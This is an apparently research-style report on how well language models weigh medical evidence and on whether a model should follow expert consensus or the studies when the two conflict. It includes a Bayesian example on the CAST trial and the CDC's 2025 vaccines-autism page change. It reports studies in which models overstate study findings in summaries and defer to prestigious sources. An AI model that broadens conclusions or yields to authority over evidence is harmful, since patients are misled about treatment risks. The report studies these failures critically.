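Language models can only roughly tell strong evidence from weak. They come fairly close to human reviewers on simple checklists about how researchers ran a study, but do worse when a rating requires judgement. When they rate the certainty of a body of evidence, they often disagree with the experts who reviewed it. Many also describe findings more broadly than the original papers did, and a respected source can sway them even when the study it cites is poor. But human reviewers often disagree about study quality too, and several of the experiments behind these findings didn't measure how well people do at the same task.

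### Who says it, and what the study was

In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) separately varied who was making a health claim and what study it rested on. Of the 12 claims they wrote, four were clearly false, such as that 5G signals break bonds in human DNA. Four exaggerated something real, such as the claim that a ketogenic diet makes counting calories largely unnecessary. The last four were reasonable but absolute, such as the claim that walking 10,000 steps a day has no extra benefit over 7,500.

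Each model first rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and gave its reasons. It then wrote a statement contradicting its own position. The researchers showed the model this statement as new information, with one of four sources and one of four studies behind it:

| Level | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An anonymous Reddit user | A pilot study of 24 people with no control group |
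| 2 | A dietitian at a community clinic | A survey of 380 people |
| 3 | A professor of epidemiology at Johns Hopkins University | A study that followed 12,400 people for ten years |
| 4 | The World Health Organization (WHO) | A randomised trial of 8,200 people, with results that three laboratories had repeated |

GPT-4o, Grok-3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-9B each answered ten times for each of the 16 possible combinations of source and study. None of these models was among the strongest available when the paper came out in June 2026.

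Qi and Lerman call their measure trust elasticity. It is the number of points a model moved towards the contradicting statement, divided by the authority level times the evidence level. The averages were:

| Model | Clearly false claims | Overstated claims | Absolute claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Grok-3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

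Every model scored lowest on the clearly false claims. Shifting position on the other claims isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, a model that agreed the extra steps are worthless should probably soften its view if a large trial finds a benefit.

Qi and Lerman used the two weakest studies to test whether a source's authority alone could sway a model. For each claim, they made eight comparisons between a less authoritative source and a more authoritative one. They conclude that higher authority produced larger shifts, but their figures support this best for GPT-4o, which shifted more for the more authoritative source in about 75% of comparisons. The other three models did so in 34% to 46%, though this count treats ties as showing no effect of authority. Some deference is reasonable, since the WHO is less likely than a Reddit user to invent a study, but a pilot study of 24 people with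 no control group is weak evidence even when the WHO cites it.

### The trouble with the score

If a model moves from 2 to 4 on the scale after the WHO cites the pilot study, it scores 2 ÷ (4 × 1) = 0.5. If it makes the same move after a Reddit user cites the large trial, it scores 2 ÷ (1 × 4) = 0.5. The score is the same whether a famous name or a good study persuaded the model.

Dividing by the evidence level can also make good evidence look unpersuasive. On one claim about dieting, Grok-3 moved two points whichever study the Reddit user cited. But its score fell as the evidence improved, from 2.00 with the pilot study to 1.00 with the survey, 0.67 with the ten-year study and 0.50 with the trial.

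The low scores for false claims are misleading for the same reason. When the WHO was the source, the models moved an average of one to two points towards the false claim, enough to go from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" or "somewhat disagree". A two-point move scores only 0.125 if the WHO cites the large trial.

The raw shifts for each combination would be more informative. Qi and Lerman give no count for the opposite comparison, where the source stays the same and the evidence improves. Their experiment therefore shows that authority can sway models, but not whether good evidence sways them more. Comparisons between models are also imprecise, because each model wrote its own opposing statements and some statements were probably more persuasive than others.

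### Which web pages win

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave older models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, a disputed question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and two real web pages, one arguing yes and the other no. The models tended to follow the page that was more relevant to the question. Adding scientific references to a page didn't make the models more likely to follow it, and sometimes made them less likely to. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question made them follow the page substantially more often. The models' own ratings of how convincing a page was had little to do with which pages had swayed their answers.

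Later work found that models do respond to the source of a claim. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, places and products. Most models favoured a government agency over a newspaper, and a newspaper over a private individual or social media user. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

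These facts were things like dates of birth, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how models judge studies. The effect of repetition could still matter in medicine, where one study may appear in many documents, as some studies of heart-rhythm drugs reportedly did.

### Checking how researchers ran a trial

Reviewers use standard tools to judge a trial's risk of bias, one of the flaws GRADE includes. The best known, RoB 2, covers five things: how researchers assigned patients to groups, whether patients received the treatment as planned, how much data is missing, how researchers measured the outcome, and whether they reported results selectively.

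Early results were poor. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* found only slight to fair agreement between Claude 2 and Cochrane's reviewers. ChatGPT-4o did better in *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, with moderate agreement on overall ratings. According to *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, its overall ratings matched those of human reviewers much more often than some human reviewers match each other, but clearly less often than the roughly 80% at the top of the human range.

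*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* compared model ratings with Cochrane's published ratings and with those of separate reviewers. When judging whether researchers had chosen which results to report, the models matched Cochrane 74% of the time and the separate reviewers 94% of the time, so the two sets of human ratings differed considerably. The models did worst at judging whether patients had received the treatment as planned, matching the human ratings between 50% and 65% of the time.

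Language models agree with human reviewers more closely when the assessment is simple. In *Can AI assess literature like experts?*, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 agreed very closely with human reviewers on two checklists with clearly defined answers, and less closely across all four tools tested, including RoB 2. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini-3Pro on a checklist for reporting observational studies. The models agreed completely with human reviewers on standard formatting but less on complex items about methods. A paper with a perfect score on such a checklist could still be unsound, because it can describe bad methods clearly.

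Asking several models may not catch an error, because they may all make the same one. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* found that ChatGPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed more closely with each other than with human experts when rating research abstracts.

### Rating a whole body of evidence

A model that follows the evidence has to estimate how certain a conclusion is, which depends on all the relevant studies together. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested models on questions about Cochrane reviews without showing them the text. GPT-5 chose the right evidence-quality label from five options 38.8% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so 32.1% of the time. GPT-4o had produced the labels from the reviews' abstracts, so some may be wrong. GPT-5 was also very poor at identifying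 reviews that reported a disagreement between observational studies and randomised trials, the kind of disagreement that preceded the reversal on hormones and heart disease.

Models did better at putting recommendations in order. Wang and Chen also had a model rate the evidence behind American Heart Association recommendations from 1 to 5. Its ratings averaged just over 4 for recommendations backed by the strongest trial evidence, and between 3.6 and 3.8 for those based on limited data or expert opinion. The order is right, but few readers would learn much from a difference of about half a point.

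*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* tested 22 smaller, downloadable models. The models did no better than chance at stating the grade of evidence behind a claim. The researcher then trained a simple statistical program to read the grade from the models' internal activity. Its median score was about 72, on a scale where guessing gets 50 and perfect sorting gets 100. Much of this signal came from the wording of the claims, and it didn't carry over to other topics or grading schemes, so it probably didn't reflect a general grasp of evidence quality.

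The test was also hard to pass. About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, and their grades depended on how each trial's automated risk-of-bias score compared with the others in the collection. A model that saw only a sentence about the finding had little information to judge by. Nearly all of the overturned practices were labeled as having had high-grade evidence before their reversal, which is doubtful for practices such as compression stockings after a stroke.

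Giving models the studies themselves is a fairer test. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models this way on 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. The possible answers were that a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, that the effect was uncertain, or that there was too little data. DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers 62% of the time, and GPT-4.1 was close behind. Models with extra medical training did worse than the general models they were built from.

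The models were less accurate when the evidence was less certain. Polzak and colleagues conclude that all the models lacked the experts' scepticism towards low-quality findings. This is a serious weakness here, because practices with poor evidence most need to be doubted. However, the models often had only a study's abstract, which may leave out the flaws that made Cochrane's reviewers cautious. The researchers also did not measure how often a second team of experts would have reached the same conclusions.

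Some older programs, built specifically to apply GRADE, did well on parts of the task. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* describes one that judged imprecision with 97% accuracy, disagreement between results with 90% and risk of bias with 73%. Another program did fairly well on risk of bias but badly on disagreement between results, so it isn't clear which parts of GRADE are hardest to automate.

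### Summaries that claim too much

A model can also misrepresent the strength of evidence when it summarises a study. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries had broadened the original conclusions by turning a finding about the study's participants into one about a whole group, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation.

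One trial found that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary of the trial called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". It left out the trial's length and the comparison with a placebo, so readers might assume there was much more evidence of safety than the trial provided.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and of the models' summaries of them, contained at least one broad conclusion:

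| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Claude was the exception, and none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. A setting that makes a model's wording less random reduced the problem.

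Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with human experts, using NEJM Journal Watch summaries of 100 full medical articles. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than in the experts' summaries. These experts were writing for other doctors, though, and a press office might exaggerate more.

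The test is strict enough to count a change from "did not result in" to "does not increase" as a broader claim, even though such a change is often harmless. The researchers tested the newest of these models in March 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The error still matters for overturned practices, because a result like CAST's holds only for certain patients.

### Weighing and predicting results

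*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) used real findings from genetics and cancer biology to test whether models adjust their probability estimates by the right amount. A typical hypothesis was that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The researchers revealed up to 16 related results one at a time, and the model gave a new probability for the hypothesis after each.

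Given one true hypothesis and one false one, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would rate the true one higher about three quarters of the time. But their probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time, mainly because they were too low. Both models also changed their estimates by more than each result justified. Igoe and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, by rewarding it for accurate probabilities, and its changes were then close to the right size. The models were given each result as a short, tidy entry, and half of the hypotheses were true by design, so weighing real medical papers may be harder.

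Another way to test a model's judgement is to ask it to predict a result. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), experts judged which of two ideas in AI research had worked better. Their majority vote was right for 48.9% of 45 pairs, about the same as chance. A system built on a language model was right for 64.4%, a difference of only seven pairs.

*SciPredict* (2026) tested how well language models and human experts could predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. The experts were right about 20% of the time, and some models did slightly better. But the experts could tell which questions they were likely to get right, while the models could not do so reliably. The experts' accuracy was 80% on the questions they considered most predictable and 5% on those they considered impossible to predict.

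*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) is the largest test on medicine, with 878 comparisons from 655 trials. Claude Sonnet 5 read each trial's plan and predicted the difference between the treated and comparison groups. Its predictions were off by about ten percentage points on average. It also gave ranges meant to contain the true result 90% of the time, but only 70% of them did. The ranges still gave some indication of accuracy, since the quarter of predictions with the narrowest ranges were off by only about four points.

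Koyun then hid the details that identified the treatment. Sonnet 5's squared error was 57% lower than that of always guessing the average result when the treatment was shown, and 46% lower when it was hidden. Most of the model's skill therefore came from knowing what trials of that kind usually find. However, another model could still guess the type of drug from the rest of the plan 45% of the time, so the treatment wasn't completely hidden.

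Sonnet 5 may also have seen some of the results during training. Koyun could check for this only with an older model, Llama 3.1 70B. On trials that finished after that model's training text ended, knowing the treatment made no measurable difference to its predictions, but there were too few of these trials to be sure. Someone predicting the outcome of CAST in 1986 would have had no published result to remember, and would have needed to judge what those particular drugs do to a damaged heart.

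## Should a model follow the evidence or the current consensus?

A model should usually recommend what the current consensus recommends. Its confidence should depend on the quality of the evidence, and it should tell the user when the evidence and the consensus conflict. This compromise has drawbacks. A model following it in 1986 would not have told heart attack patients to refuse rhythm drugs, and models today will sometimes have to tell a patient that very little evidence supports a guideline.

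### The case for following consensus

Most people who ask a health question can't judge the studies themselves. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that it is often more rational for a layperson to trust an expert than to reason alone, even without seeing the expert's evidence. Cardiologists also know much that never reaches a journal, such as which patients stop taking a drug because it makes them dizzy. A guideline committee pools the experience of many cardiologists, while a model has only written sources.

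Consensus also has a decent record. Most of the strongest recommendations in American heart guidelines lasted until the next edition, even those based on opinion. Someone who knows only that a recommendation is in a current guideline should assume it is probably right.

When most consensus recommendations are right, it is hard for a model to improve on them by spotting the mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A model correctly rejects 70 of them, but it also rejects 180 of the 900 that are right. It would then be wrong in 180 of the 250 cases where it departed from consensus, or 72%. These numbers are invented, but current models can only roughly tell strong evidence from weak, so a high rate of false alarms is a realistic worry.

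Doctors are also accountable in ways a model isn't. A doctor can examine the patient, see him again next month and lose her licence for negligence. If a chatbot talks a man out of a drug he needs, it may never receive any sign that something went wrong.

Finally, if a model departs from the consensus, its mistakes could be hard to correct. A guideline is public and has a date and named authors, so other experts can find its mistakes and complain, but conversations with a chatbot are mostly private, and a bad answer could go unnoticed for a long time. A popular model could also give the same bad answer to millions of people, while a doctor with an eccentric view of beta-blockers affects only her own patients. Scale alone is a weaker reason to follow the consensus, because a mistaken consensus also reaches a great many people, as it did with encainide and flecainide. A model that defers to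 experts spreads their mistakes further, even though it adds none of its own.

### When is agreement evidence?

Agreement among experts is good evidence if they reached their views separately. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time about whether a treatment works. Her endorsement is four times as likely if the treatment works than if it doesn't, so it turns even odds into 4 to 1. Endorsements from three such experts who judged independently turn even odds into 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. But if the second and third just repeat the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

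Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, argues that if a guru's followers would agree with the guru whether or not the guru was right, their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. Experts are rarely that passive, but they read the same journals and attend the same lectures. This matters a great deal for language models, because training text contains an enormous number of endorsements and little information about which are independent.

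Experts can also reach their views separately and still share a mistake. Miller (2013), in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?*, argues that a consensus is more likely to reflect knowledge if it appears to rest on several different lines of evidence, if the experts share standards for judging that evidence, and if they are socially diverse. The 1990s consensus on hormones and heart disease appeared to meet the first condition, since many observational studies supported it. But the studies had the same confounding, so a tenth study of the same kind added much less than one randomised trial would have.

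Hall (2004), in *Two Mistakes About Credence and Chance*, distinguishes trusting people because they have more information from trusting them because they are better at judging what information means. A guideline committee usually has both advantages. When a new trial comes out that the committee hasn't seen, it loses some of its advantage in information but is still better at judging evidence. A model that has seen the trial can sensibly defer by asking what the committee would probably conclude if it knew about the trial.

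The man with the beta-blocker is in this situation, because guideline committees haven't yet considered the latest of the five trials. A model shouldn't repeat the old advice as if those trials didn't exist. It also shouldn't substitute its own reading of them and ignore how cardiologists have interpreted similar results. Estimating what a committee would say is difficult, but a model can look, for example, at how the same committee treated earlier trials and what its members have written since.

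### The case for following the evidence

Consensus can rest on habit or, as with the heart-rhythm drugs, on a surrogate endpoint. Even broad agreement among experts can't replace a trial that nobody has run.

Consensus also lags behind the evidence. Committees meet every few years, and some researchers defend a claim long after a large trial has refuted it, as they did with vitamin E. A model that waits for experts to agree will keep giving the old advice when a patient would gain most from hearing about the new trial.

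It isn't always clear which consensus to follow, either. As with beta-blockers, two pieces of official advice from the same country can conflict. Medical societies in different countries may disagree, and specialists may disagree with general practitioners. A model told to follow the consensus still has to choose which view to follow, and it probably can't do so sensibly without looking at the evidence.

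The argument I find most persuasive for this side concerns confidence.

Guidelines tend to word their recommendations firmly, whether the support is five large trials or a committee's opinion. If a model repeats that wording, a patient can't tell which advice is well supported. Even if nearly all the advice is right, the patient loses information they might have used.

### How sceptical should a model be?

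The philosopher Jacob Stegenga takes the case against consensus much further. In *Medical Nihilism* (2018), Stegenga argues that people should have little confidence in medical interventions in general, even after seeing favourable studies. The argument uses Bayes' theorem, the formal rule for updating, and has three parts:

- Few treatments work as well as insulin or penicillin, and doctors have abandoned many that once looked promising. The starting probability that a new one works well should therefore be low.
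- Studies of treatments often find small or conflicting effects, which is not what one would expect if the treatments worked well.
- Researchers can design, analyse and publish studies in ways that favour a treatment, so favourable results are fairly likely even if it doesn't work.

Suppose, for illustration, that a treatment has a 20% chance of working, and that a study has a 70% chance of a favourable result if the treatment works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. A favourable result then raises the chance that the treatment works to only about 30%. If the study is instead a rigorous trial, with an 80% chance of a favourable result if the treatment works and a 5% chance if it doesn't, a favourable result raises the chance to 80%. Stegenga's conclusion therefore depends on how easily bias can produce a favourable result, which varies a lot between studies.

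Holman (2019), in *In Defense of Meta-analysis*, answers some of Stegenga's earlier criticisms of how researchers pool studies. Holman argues that critics often overlook existing methods for dealing with these problems, or describe problems that also affect other kinds of evidence. Reversals are also less common than Stegenga's thesis might suggest. Most highly cited claims that researchers seriously retested held up, and high-certainty results in Cochrane reviews seldom changed. Stegenga could reply that a stable result can still show only a small benefit, as is true of many common drugs.

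A language model that applied general scepticism, lowering its confidence in every treatment by the same amount, would be too doubtful about insulin and might still be too confident about the next drug that turns out to be harmful, as encainide did. Stegenga's third point is more useful when applied selectively. Companies have more reason to exaggerate a benefit than to invent a harm, so an unfavourable result from a publicly funded trial such as CAST deserves more trust than a favourable one from a manufacturer.

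### A worked example: two observers and one trial

CAST shows how much starting confidence matters. Two hypothetical observers in early 1989 both expect encainide and flecainide to reduce deaths by 30%, but one is as confident as many specialists were, while the other is less sure because the evidence concerns extra heartbeats, not survival. Their starting beliefs, or priors, are illustrative, since nobody measured cardiologists' beliefs in this form.

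The calculation uses the natural logarithm of the relative risk. On this scale, zero means no effect, and halving the risk is as far from zero as doubling it. A 30% reduction is a relative risk of 0.70, and ln 0.70 = −0.357. Each observer's beliefs follow a bell curve centred on that value, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for the confident observer and 0.5 for the cautious one. The confident observer is therefore 95% sure that the drugs reduce deaths by between 6% and 48%. The cautious observer's 95% range runs from a 74% reduction to an 86% increase.

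The interim result in *Preliminary report* was a relative risk of 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. On the log scale:

- The estimate is ln 2.5 = 0.916.
- The interval runs from ln 1.6 = 0.470 to ln 4.5 = 1.504, a width of 1.034.
- A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 1.034 ÷ 3.92 = 0.2638.

Each observer now averages their prior with the trial result, weighting each by 1 divided by its standard deviation squared, so that more precise information counts for more. The weights are 1 ÷ 0.15² = 44.4 for the confident prior, 1 ÷ 0.5² = 4 for the cautious one and 1 ÷ 0.2638² = 14.4 for the trial.

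For the confident observer, the new average is (44.4 × −0.357 + 14.4 × 0.916) ÷ (44.4 + 14.4), or about −0.05. For the cautious observer, it is (4 × −0.357 + 14.4 × 0.916) ÷ (4 + 14.4), or about 0.64. The new standard deviation is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, which is 0.13 for the confident observer and 0.23 for the cautious one. For each observer, the chance that the drugs increase deaths is the share of the new curve above zero.

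| | Confident observer | Cautious observer |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk expected before the trial | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chance of harm before the trial | 1% | 24% |
| Share of the total weight given to the trial | 24% | 78% |
| Relative risk after the trial | About 0.95 | About 1.9 |
| 95% range after the trial | 0.74 to 1.23 | 1.20 to 2.99 |
| Chance of harm after the trial | 36% | 99.7% |

The two observers started with the same best guess and saw the same deaths, yet the confident one still thinks the drugs probably help. If a second trial of the same size found the same result, the confident observer would raise their estimate of the chance that the drugs do harm to 89%. In that second trial, another 34 patients would have died on the drugs beyond the number who died on the placebo.

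Both observers did the arithmetic correctly, but the confident one started from a mistaken prior, which carries about three times the weight of the trial. That prior would have been reasonable if three earlier trials, each as informative as CAST, had all pointed to a 30% reduction in deaths. No trial had shown such a reduction. If those trials had existed, the confident observer would have been right to doubt CAST's result, and the cautious one would have been too easily swayed.

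A model can weigh more than one prior and update the weights as evidence arrives. CAST's result was about 280 times more likely under the cautious prior than under the confident one, because the confident prior gave almost no chance to a relative risk as high as 2.5. Suppose a model had given the confident prior a 95% chance of being right and the cautious one 5%. After the trial, those figures would be about 6% and 94%, and the overall chance of harm would be about 96%. A small initial allowance for expert overconfidence would therefore have been enough for the model to conclude that harm was likely.

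These figures are rough. The 2.5 may be too high because the trial stopped early, and real beliefs seldom follow a neat bell curve. Someone who thought, as Stegenga might, that the drugs were as likely to harm as to help would have ended up even surer of harm than the cautious observer.

### What developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. It says Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even if that is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and should "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". Deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy count as "epistemic cowardice" and violate its standard of honesty. A model that had good reason to doubt a guideline and replied only "ask your doctor" would arguably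 fail this standard.

Askell and colleagues also worry that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They want Claude to be wary of promoting its views, to help people weigh evidence for themselves, and to avoid making everyone think alike. The last of these is also a reason not to defer blindly to the consensus, since a model that gave everyone the official view without expressing any doubt would make opinion more uniform too.

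These passages fit together if the first is about how confident Claude should be and the second is about how hard it should try to persuade. On that reading, Claude could tell the man with the beta-blocker that the case for the drug has weakened, explain why, and leave the decision to him and his doctor. The constitution doesn't work through a medical case like this one, but Anthropic says it may give Claude more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice. Those guidelines take priority over general helpfulness but should never conflict with the constitution.

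In another passage, Askell and colleagues consider it honest to explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that the answer explains the practice without endorsing it. They add that Claude should be careful where such answers could do harm, and they give alternative medicine as an example. By the same reasoning, a model can directly answer a medical student who asks what the 2025 guideline recommends, but a patient who asks whether to take the drug is asking for more than what the guideline says.

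The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), asks models to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and to emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support". Where there are several views, a model should give each one attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This instruction combines consensus and evidence but gives no rule for cases where they conflict. For example, in 2008 the use of compression stockings after a stroke was widely accepted but supported by almost no direct evidence.

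In other parts of that version, OpenAI wants models to inform users on medical questions without giving definitive advice that should come from a licensed professional. It also wants them to express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does, and it lists outdated information as one cause of uncertainty.

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can change some of this behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only explicit instructions can override. A hospital could presumably tell its assistant to answer only from the hospital's guidelines. That might suit staff who need consistent procedures, but a patient using the same assistant would need to know about the restriction.

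OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* record a change in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could matter when someone asks about the best dose of a treatment that doesn't work. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a larger revision, published on 29 October 2026, as a reorganisation around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty now includes being truthful about a model's uncertainty, and care includes following relevant professional norms. These could conflict in medicine, where professional norms usually mean following guidelines.

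In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version of the Spec with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A guideline that conflicts with a recent trial is one such difficult case.

Neither company claims that its models always behave as intended. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about intended behaviour and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

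### Acting on consensus, with confidence set by evidence

Under the middle position, a model follows the consensus by default in what it recommends, but bases its confidence on the quality of the evidence. When consensus and evidence conflict, it reports both. In 2008, for example, it would have reported that guidelines recommended compression stockings after a stroke, but that nobody had properly tested whether they worked in stroke patients.

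This separation makes sense because people often have to act before the evidence is good. Before CAST, even the cautious observer expected the drugs to reduce deaths by about 21% on average, allowing for the chance that they were harmful. Someone with those beliefs who cared only about survival would have taken the drug. The observers' different levels of confidence affected how much they should have wanted a trial and how they should have responded to its results.

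A model that took this position would therefore have given the same recommendation to many of the people who took the drugs in the 1980s, which is a real drawback. But it would also have told them that no trial had shown the drugs to prolong life. A man whose extra heartbeats didn't bother him might then have declined the drug, or joined the trial, where he would have had a chance of getting the placebo.

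If confidence in a guideline falls far enough, a model should drop the default of following it and change its recommendation as well as its confidence. After CAST's interim result, the cautious observer was 99.7% sure that the drugs increased deaths. It would be absurd to tell a patient that a pill is almost certainly dangerous and then recommend it because the guideline hasn't changed.

That point depends on what could go wrong with each choice. A patient with few symptoms who was taking encainide in April 1989 faced a serious risk if he continued, and the benefit he hoped for had probably never existed. A model should have told him to contact his doctor urgently about stopping. For the man taking the beta-blocker, the pooled trials suggest that the drug makes little difference either way, but stopping abruptly could bring on a heart attack. He can safely keep taking it until he sees his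 doctor, so the model should keep to the default.

### Does this license contrarian answers?

Critics could object that this lets a model cast doubt on almost anything. Few recommendations in heart guidelines rest on the highest level of evidence, and people who sell unproven remedies often point out that official advice is poorly supported. A model that mentioned every weakness in the evidence might drive patients away from treatments that work.

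Doubt about a treatment isn't evidence for the alternative. In 2000 there was little evidence for keeping peanuts away from infants, but that alone didn't show that feeding them peanuts was safe. If someone asks whether to replace a drug with a herbal supplement, the model should hold the supplement to the same standard as the drug, and the supplement will often have weaker evidence. The model should also give the risks of doing nothing the same scrutiny.

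The position also makes a model firmer where the evidence is strong. If an official body weakens its wording without new studies, as happened with the American government's web page on vaccines and autism, the model should stay as confident as it was. A contrarian, or a model that simply followed official bodies, would treat the change as a reason for doubt.

A model can usually report the evidence without forming its own view of it. Many guidelines publish a rating of the evidence beside each recommendation, so a model can tell a patient when the committee itself judged the support to be weak. This doesn't go against the consensus, because the rating is part of the guideline.

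The objection is strongest when a model has to judge for itself, usually because a trial has come out since the guideline. A model could mistake a small, flawed study for a decisive one, and the earlier calculation about false alarms shows how often that might happen. One safeguard is to require details the user's doctor can check. The model would give the trial's name, date and number of patients, say whether it measured the outcome the patient cares about, and note that the guideline came first. If it can't supply these details, it should stay with the consensus. This rule would sometimes keep a model from raising a correct doubt. In 1986, it would have stopped anyone who suspected the rhythm drugs on biological grounds alone from saying so.

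## What should a model say when official guidance changes but the evidence has not?

A model should report the new official position accurately, say that the evidence hasn't changed, and stay as confident as it was before. This became a practical problem on 19 November 2025, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. A model that treated the newest official page as the truth would have changed its answer.

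### The old wording and the new

CDC wrote in the 30 December 2024 version of *Autism and Vaccines* that studies had shown "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". It cited reviews by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, and nine studies of thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. It also cited a study of antigens, the substances in vaccines that prompt the body to make antibodies. In that study, children with autism had received the same total amount of antigen as children without it.

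In the new version, the CDC calls its old statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". It also says that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link, and that federal agencies spread the old statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy.

The CDC's rewritten page still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", now with an asterisk. In a footnote, the CDC explained that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The approval of the chair, Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a doctor, was critical in making Robert F. Kennedy Jr. health secretary, with authority over the CDC. Kennedy has claimed without evidence that vaccines cause autism. According to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change,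 scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, Kennedy promised Cassidy that he would not remove statements to the contrary from the website.

Medical societies objected at once. The American Academy of Pediatrics counted more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, and concluded that there was no link (Patient Care Online, 2025). The National Foundation for Infectious Diseases called the agency's new claim "a blatant falsehood" (NFID, 2025). Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer in August, told CIDRAP News that the agency's scientists had nothing to do with the change.

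Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy founded, celebrated "the biggest health reversal of our lifetime". The change would count as a reversal in this report's sense only if better evidence had appeared, so the next step is to check what the agency cited.

### What the agency cites

The CDC quotes official reviews from 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021 on the vaccines that babies receive in their first year. All of them found too little evidence to say whether vaccines containing a whooping cough component cause autism. The agency has a point, since researchers have studied these vaccines much less directly than the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine.

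But the reviewers meant that there were few usable studies, which isn't a sign of harm. The 2012 reviewers found only one study of autism and the whooping cough vaccine. It did show an association, but it relied on reports of suspected side effects that anyone could submit, and it had no unvaccinated children for comparison. The 2014 reviewers found one study of autism and the hepatitis B vaccine, in which parents reported autism three times as often if their child had received the vaccine in the first month of life. The reviewers judged this insufficient to show an association.

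Researchers have also tested aluminium, which many infant vaccines contain to strengthen the immune response and which critics of these vaccines blame more often than any other ingredient. Pharmacy Times' *CDC's Autism Statement Sparks New Concerns Over Vaccine Safety Messaging* cites a Danish study of 1.2 million children that found no association with autism. The CDC discusses what appears to be the same study but highlights its supplementary tables. In one of them, each extra milligram of aluminium was linked to a statistically significant 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome among children born between 2007 and 2018. However, about five in 100 such comparisons can be expected to be significant by chance alone. The CDC also points to higher rates of some conditions at moderate exposure, but concedes that risk did not rise steadily with the dose.

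The agency accepts that official reviewers found strong evidence against a link between MMR and autism, but it discounts the studies behind that judgement. It notes that the Institute of Medicine gave weight to only four of the studies it examined in 2012, and says critics have found serious flaws in those four too. It also objects that the studies are observational, that foreign children follow different vaccination schedules, and that an average could hide harm to a vulnerable group.

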